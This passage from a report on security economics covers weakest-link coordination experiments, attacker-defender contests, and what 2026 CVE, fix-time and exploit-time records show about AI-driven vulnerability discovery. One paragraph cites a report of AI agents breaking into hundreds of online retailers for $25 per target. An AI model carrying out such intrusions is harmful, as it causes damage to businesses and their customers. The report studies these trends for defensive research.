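Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. As in the example of the two vendors, any effort level that all the players share is an equilibrium, and they all prefer the highest one. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round and later changed the cost of effort and the size of the groups.

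| Group | Cost per unit of effort | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same people | Free | 96% reached the highest effort by the fifth round |
| The same people | $0.10 again | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
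| Pairs with a new partner each round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

The large groups ended up close to the worst equilibrium, although everybody could see that the best one paid almost twice as much. To see why, suppose players consider only efforts of 7 and 1. Choosing 7 pays off if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else does too. A player with one partner needs to be only 50% sure of that person, but with 15 others who decide independently, each of them must be more than 95% likely to choose 7.

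Crawford attributes the decline to learning. In a large group, a single low choice makes low effort the better choice for everyone in that round. Players who expect the next round to resemble the last then reduce their effort, and nothing leads them to raise it again. In a fixed pair, a player can choose high effort for a few rounds to encourage the other to follow, but this doesn't work if partners keep changing.

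Free effort solved the problem because nobody risked anything by choosing 7. AI makes security work cheaper but not free, and the experimenters did not test a partial cut in cost. In the same calculation, if the cost falls from $0.10 to $0.01, the required chance that everyone else chooses 7 falls to 5%, which means each of the 15 others must be about 82% likely to choose it. This should make cooperation easier, but a group with a few unreliable members could still fail.

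The students returned to low effort when the cost came back. If vendors respond the same way, free model credits may raise their effort only until the credits run out.

Effort was more stable when one careless person could not hold everyone back. In related experiments with groups of nine, pay depended on the group's median effort and on how close each player was to it. Each group settled at its first-round median instead of falling to the lowest effort. A system that can tolerate a few careless vendors may therefore keep the level of care it starts with.

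Di Girolamo (2015) also found an effect of group size in a ten-round version of the lowest-effort game, with groups of three coordinating more easily than groups of six.

### Protection, backups and missing information

In the experiments above, the players knew the rule and soon learned the group's lowest or median effort. Vendors often don't know how their security depends on others or how careful those others are. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang tried to reproduce this uncertainty with students at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*.

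Each student controlled two sliders on a screen, one for protection and one for self-insurance. A game lasted 150 rounds of five seconds each. An attack came roughly once every three rounds, and its chance of succeeding against everyone depended on the least protected player. The researchers did not tell the students this, or how many others were in their group.

The theory predicts that the members of a group will either all protect themselves equally and buy no insurance, or all insure fully and buy no protection. None of the three groups settled on either. One pair reached high protection but kept buying a lot of insurance, although few attacks got through. In a group of three, one player soon chose little protection and a lot of insurance, and another came close to the same strategy, but the third player never adapted to them.

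This was a pilot with only seven participants, so it can't show how common such mistakes are, but it suggests that a lack of information can keep people from reaching any equilibrium, good or bad. Models in which a cheaper tool moves a group from one equilibrium to another may describe where vendors would end up after years of learning rather than what they do in the first year.

### How people attack

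*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, which found that attackers concentrate on one target, reports an experiment in which 96 Purdue University undergraduates played as attackers and defenders of a network of four targets. The attacker needed to win one target, and the defender had to hold all four. Players changed opponents every round and switched roles halfway through.

In one version of the experiment, the higher spender on a target always won it. In the other, a player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending on the target, as in Hausken's contest.

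If the higher spender always wins, the attacker should attack at most one target, chosen at random. An early version of *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* reports that people attacked a single target more than 80% of the time. If the chance of winning depends on each side's share of the spending, the attacker should spread its spending evenly across targets, because each additional unit spent on one target achieves less. But people attacked at most one target more than half the time and all four less than a quarter of the time, according to the paper's 2018 version.

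The paper suggests that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough. AI agents may not do the same, since they can work through a list of targets with little extra effort. A defender who assumes attackers will concentrate on one target could therefore underestimate automated attacks.

The experiment also set the attacker's prize at either 40 or 80 tokens, while a successful defense was worth 200. In the model, a larger prize has the same effect as a cheaper attack. In theory, doubling the prize lowers the chance that the network holds from 48% to 26% if the odds depend on each side's share of the spending, and from 60% to 31% if the higher spender always wins. As predicted, attackers spent more and won more often under both rules when the prize was larger, while defenders spent less.

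So cheaper attacks may lead some defenders to spend less. However, attackers and defenders both spent more on average than the theory predicts, as people usually do in such contests. Real defenders may therefore be less likely to give up than the models suggest.

### From students to vendors

The experiments support Varian's assumption that parties reach the best weakest-link equilibrium when pairs work together for a long time, but contradict it for large groups whose members can't communicate. The 0.75 reliability calculated earlier for that equilibrium is therefore probably too high for a large group with the same incentives, and most shared software involves many vendors.

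Vendors may coordinate better than these students did, because they can talk, sign contracts and inspect one another's public code. A large vendor can also refuse to use a component until its maintainer meets a standard. Varian's negligence rule gives vendors a further reason to coordinate that the students didn't have.

Other differences point the opposite way. The students in the lowest-effort game all faced the same payoffs, so their groups failed only because the players doubted one another. Vendors have different benefits and costs, so under the weakest-link rule the least motivated vendor limits the rest even if they all trust one another. The students learned their group's lowest effort within minutes, but a vendor may not learn of a partner's neglect until a break-in years later. A product can also have far more than 16 contributors. With 200 developers and the students' payoffs,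 making the full effort would be worthwhile for a developer only if each of the others was about 99.7% likely to do the same.

Experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When effort became costly again, the large groups already knew the game, yet they fell to the lowest effort level faster than before. Crawford concludes that learning to expect this pattern reinforces it.

The students in the lowest-effort game could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session. A company risks much more and has managers and lawyers who check its decisions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect, such as the effect of group size, than about how many vendors would neglect their security.

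### What changed in the CVE records

Public vulnerability records cover real vendors, but no one assigned those vendors to a weakest-link, best-shot or total-effort rule, or randomly gave half of them AI. Lbath and colleagues analyzed 304,028 CVE records published from 2018 to October 2026. The table compares the last two years.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
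| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of scored flaws rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Records naming an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

The monthly count of CVE records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, with increases in every class of flaw. Six of the organizations that issue these records (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft) accounted for two-thirds of the growth.

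Vendors' records on their own software grew by a factor of 2.8, compared with 1.6 for third parties (see the comparison of ecosystems). From 2019 to 2025, vendors' records never grew by a factor of more than 1.3 in a year. The growth rates for vendors and third parties imply that vendors' records rose from roughly 22,000 to 61,000. If they had matched their fastest earlier growth, vendors would have issued about 29,000, more than 30,000 fewer than that estimate.

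Only 2,290 records across all issuers name an AI system, less than 5% of the total increase. Most records don't name any tool, so AI's contribution could be close to that number or more than ten times as large. Lbath and colleagues treat the named records as a lower bound. They think the faster growth among vendors suggests that code owners have gained the most from AI, since vendors could already read their own code before 2026 and something else must have changed.

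The rise in severity is harder to attribute to AI, partly because it began earlier. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the share of flaws rated critical or high rose from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. Flaws credited to AI systems were also about as likely to be severe as other flaws from the same issuers. Severity rose even within the same issuers and types of flaw, so the rise isn't just a result of more reports from issuers that tend to give high scores. AI may have helped people find severe flaws that had been hidden for years, but the scores alone can't establish that.

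The people finding flaws also changed. Newcomers' share of credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, which suggests that an established group was making more of the discoveries. In 2026 newcomers' share rose, and the number of different finders grew faster than the number of records with a named finder, which rose 2.1-fold. The reporter with no coding experience who found a flaw in a WordPress plugin fits this pattern.

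These counts cover only the 43% of 2026 records that name a finder. A person who uses two names is counted twice, and a company that starts crediting its staff individually adds many "new" finders at once. But such changes would have to be very large to produce the whole increase.

### Why the time to fix stayed the same

If repair is the bottleneck, we might expect fixes to take longer as reports pile up. Lbath and colleagues looked for this in a sample of 1,417 disclosures from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that reports flaws to vendors and publishes the dates of each report and release. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

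The most recent quarter has a median of 148 days, the highest in the series. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the high median may be due to chance or may be the first sign of a delay.

The median can stay steady even if vendors are falling behind. The program gives vendors 120 days, and many may plan their releases around that deadline. The median also includes only flaws that vendors fixed. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports and fixes each one in 100 days. The next year it receives 200, fixes 100 in 100 days each and leaves the rest waiting. The median is 100 days in both years, although half the reports in the second year have no fix.

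None of the sampled disclosures credits an AI system, so the sample can show whether AI-written reports outside it are slowing vendors down, but not how vendors handle those reports. The earlier figures on bulk reports, most of which remain unfixed, suggest that handling differs widely between programs.

The median is also the wrong statistic for testing the weakest-link rule. If 99 of a product's 100 components are fixed within 100 days and one never is, the median looks fine, but an attacker can still get in through the unfixed component.

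### Are attacks coming sooner?

Companies and researchers measure the time to attack differently, and their results seem to conflict. Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and also report the measures used by the security companies Mandiant and VulnCheck.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to CISA listing, for flaws listed within 90 days | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
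| Share of CISA's entries listed on or before the day of the record | 24 to 30% in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Mandiant: average time from fix to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck: share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of disclosure | No clear change by mid-2026 |
| Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |

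A negative time means the attack came before the fix. Mandiant's average fell sharply, but the other measures did not show attacks coming sooner.

These results can all be true. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before it. The average is −7 days, but the median is 3. A few secret attacks that last for months can pull Mandiant's average below zero even if the timing for the typical flaw doesn't change. The measures also count from different dates, the fix or the CVE record, and either can come first.

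Mandiant's figures do not show that AI made attacks faster. The average time to exploit a flaw had already fallen from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The latest figure, for 2025, also predates the surge.

CISA's figures are poor evidence that AI has had no effect. The median was already a few days in 2022, so even a large increase in attackers' speed might barely change it. The listing date also records when CISA decided to list a flaw, rather than when the flaw was first attacked. Both measures cover only flaws that somebody attacked. If AI lets criminals use flaws they would previously have ignored, the number of attacks could rise while the median stays the same or gets longer.

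Counts of exploited flaws would be more informative, but the two mentioned earlier disagree. Mosk found no change, while Google's researchers counted about two-thirds more exploited flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025.

### What the models predict

Each model contains a technological claim about how efforts combine, such as whether a second search adds anything to the first, and a behavioral claim about who will make an effort. Evidence can support one claim and contradict the other.

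The predictions about attacks also depend on what the attacker wants. In the security games of Grossklags and colleagues, a censor who wants to remove a document from the internet faces a best-shot system, because every copy has to be taken down. An attacker who wants to slow down a file transfer shared by many machines faces a total-effort system.

| Model | Who finds flaws | Who fixes them | Who suffers attacks | What 2026 showed | Does this separate the models? |
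|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Everyone, at the level of the least motivated | Every owner, with the slowest setting the level | Everyone, through the least careful party | Findings rose although many parties did little; no data on the slowest fixers | Yes for finding, where it fails; no for fixing or attacks |
| Total effort | The most motivated party, while others free ride | The most motivated party | Everyone, less often as combined effort grows | Vendors' own records grew most, but thousands of new finders joined in | Partly: findings add up, but many parties search |
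| Best shot | One party, perhaps not the most motivated | One party, perhaps not the most motivated | Nobody, while the best defense holds | New searches kept finding more flaws; one fix often served all users | Partly: it fits writing a fix better than finding flaws |
| Attacker who chooses victims | No prediction | No prediction | The easiest or most profitable victims | Catalogues list flaws, not victims | No |

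The three models are easiest to tell apart in the records of flaw discovery. The number of flaws found rose with the number of finders, as it should if their efforts add up. Under a strict weakest-link rule, thousands of additional searchers would achieve nothing as long as one party did no searching, and under a strict best-shot rule, one excellent search would leave nothing for the others to find.

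The same figures don't fit the free riding that Varian predicts under total effort, probably because bug finders also work for bounties and credit. Each vendor also has its own code to search, so vendors aren't all contributing to one shared good.

We can't tell from the records whether one motivated party does the repair work or every owner keeps pace with the slowest, because the records give dates for flaws but don't show how a product's components depend on one another. Companies with their own staff fix more of the flaws they find, but that is consistent with every model in which those companies have a higher benefit-cost ratio.

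The predictions about victims are the least tested. CISA's catalogue has one entry per flaw, however many companies were attacked through it, and doesn't record their size. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by Gambit Security on AI agents that were breaking into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. We would expect this kind of campaign if cheap attempts make small victims profitable. But one campaign isn't enough to show that attackers have shifted toward small firms, and Lbath and colleagues know of no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

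### Have defenders kept up, or have attackers not started?

Lbath and colleagues leave open two explanations for why the times to fix and to attack stayed steady. One is that defenders handled the larger number of severe findings without slowing down. The other is that attackers are not yet using AI on a large scale, or are using it in ways the catalogues don't record.

The explanations lead to different forecasts. If defenders have kept up, they may be able to continue doing so as long as their staff and tools keep growing. If attackers have been slow to adopt AI, the calm could end even if defenders change nothing.

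A count of attempted attacks, including failed ones, would help to decide between them. If attempts have tripled while successful break-ins have stayed the same, defenders are stopping a larger share of attacks. If neither number has changed, attackers probably haven't changed their methods much yet. Decoy computers could supply some of these counts, but they would miss attackers who choose their victims carefully.

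Other gaps in the records, including some about which tool found a flaw, affect both explanations. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* examined Anthropic's public list of findings about three weeks after the list launched in 2026. The list showed 27 fixed flaws but gave CVE numbers for only 14, although all 27 had one. A researcher who relied on those numbers to identify AI findings would have missed almost half of the fixed flaws. The list also left out the only CVE Anthropic mentioned when it announced the project.

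Even when a record names who found a flaw, someone else may have found it first. In several cases, Garrity found a fix dated before Anthropic's report, perhaps because someone else had already reported the flaw. Crediting Anthropic with these fixes would overstate the effect of its model.

CVE counts can also change because reporting habits change. If a project starts requesting CVE numbers for minor fixes it used to publish without them, its count rises even if it finds no more flaws than before. The count can fall if maintainers are too busy to write advisories. A flaw that a model finds in April may not get a CVE record until October. At the time of Garrity's review, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate flaws. An increase in records several months later could therefore reflect how fast people worked through the backlog rather than how many flaws AI was finding that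 month.

The attack catalogues have the opposite problem, because they include only attacks that somebody noticed. A large company with a security team is more likely to discover a break-in and trace it to a particular flaw than a small shop with a compromised website plugin. If AI moves attacks toward small victims, as the models of attackers' profits predict, the catalogues could miss the change that researchers are looking for.

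### A comparison that could tell the models apart

A better test would group products by vendor size and by whether updates are automatic or manual. For each group, researchers could compare the number of successful attacks per 1,000 installations before the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 with the number after the release of GLM-5.3 in August.

If slow installation of updates is the main weakness, attacks should increase most where updates are manual, regardless of vendor size. If the main weakness is vendors' ability to write fixes, attacks should increase most for small vendors, even those with automatic updates. If attackers are moving into software that used to be unprofitable, attacks should increase most for products with few users. A small team can have many users, as curl does, so researchers would have to measure users and staff separately.

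Suppose yearly attacks per 1,000 installations rise from 4 to 10 for small vendors with manual updates, and from 4 to 5 for small vendors with automatic updates. The increase is 5 attacks larger in the first group, which suggests that manual updating matters. Comparing changes removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one having always attracted more attackers.

But attackers can move between groups. If 100 attacks are split evenly at first, and attackers then direct 70 at products with manual updates and 30 at the others, the gap between the groups grows from 0 to 40 attacks while the total stays the same. Researchers would need to report the total as well, or they could mistake a change of victims for an increase in harm.

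This comparison would show which step of defense is weakest, but not how the vendors' efforts combine. For that, researchers need products whose components have the same average repair time but different extremes. Suppose product A has ten components that each take 30 days to repair, while product B has nine that take 20 days and one that takes 120, so both average 30 days. If attacks depend on average effort, the two products should do about equally well. Under the weakest-link rule, product B should do much worse. If attacks depend on the best component, product B should do better.

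Researchers would have to compare many pairs of products like these, because any two will differ in other ways too. They would also need to know which components an attacker can reach. A slow component behind a strong barrier doesn't make a product easy to attack, so counting it could make the weakest-link rule look wrong when the barrier is what protects the product.

Nobody publishes all the data needed for these comparisons. Vendors know how many people use their products, while insurers and the firms that investigate break-ins know more about the victims. The reports that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires from manufacturers link exploited flaws to particular products, but they began only in September 2026, so they don't cover the period before capable models spread.

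A randomized trial would be easier to interpret. If more open-source projects want help than a company can support at once, the company could use a lottery to give some a scanner, give others a scanner and a person to help with repairs, and have the rest wait a few months. If the scanner alone led to many more reports but few more fixes, those projects would be limited by their capacity to make repairs. Attacks on any one project are probably too rare to compare in such a short trial, but the number of flaws fixed and the time users wait for an update would show which kind of help does more.
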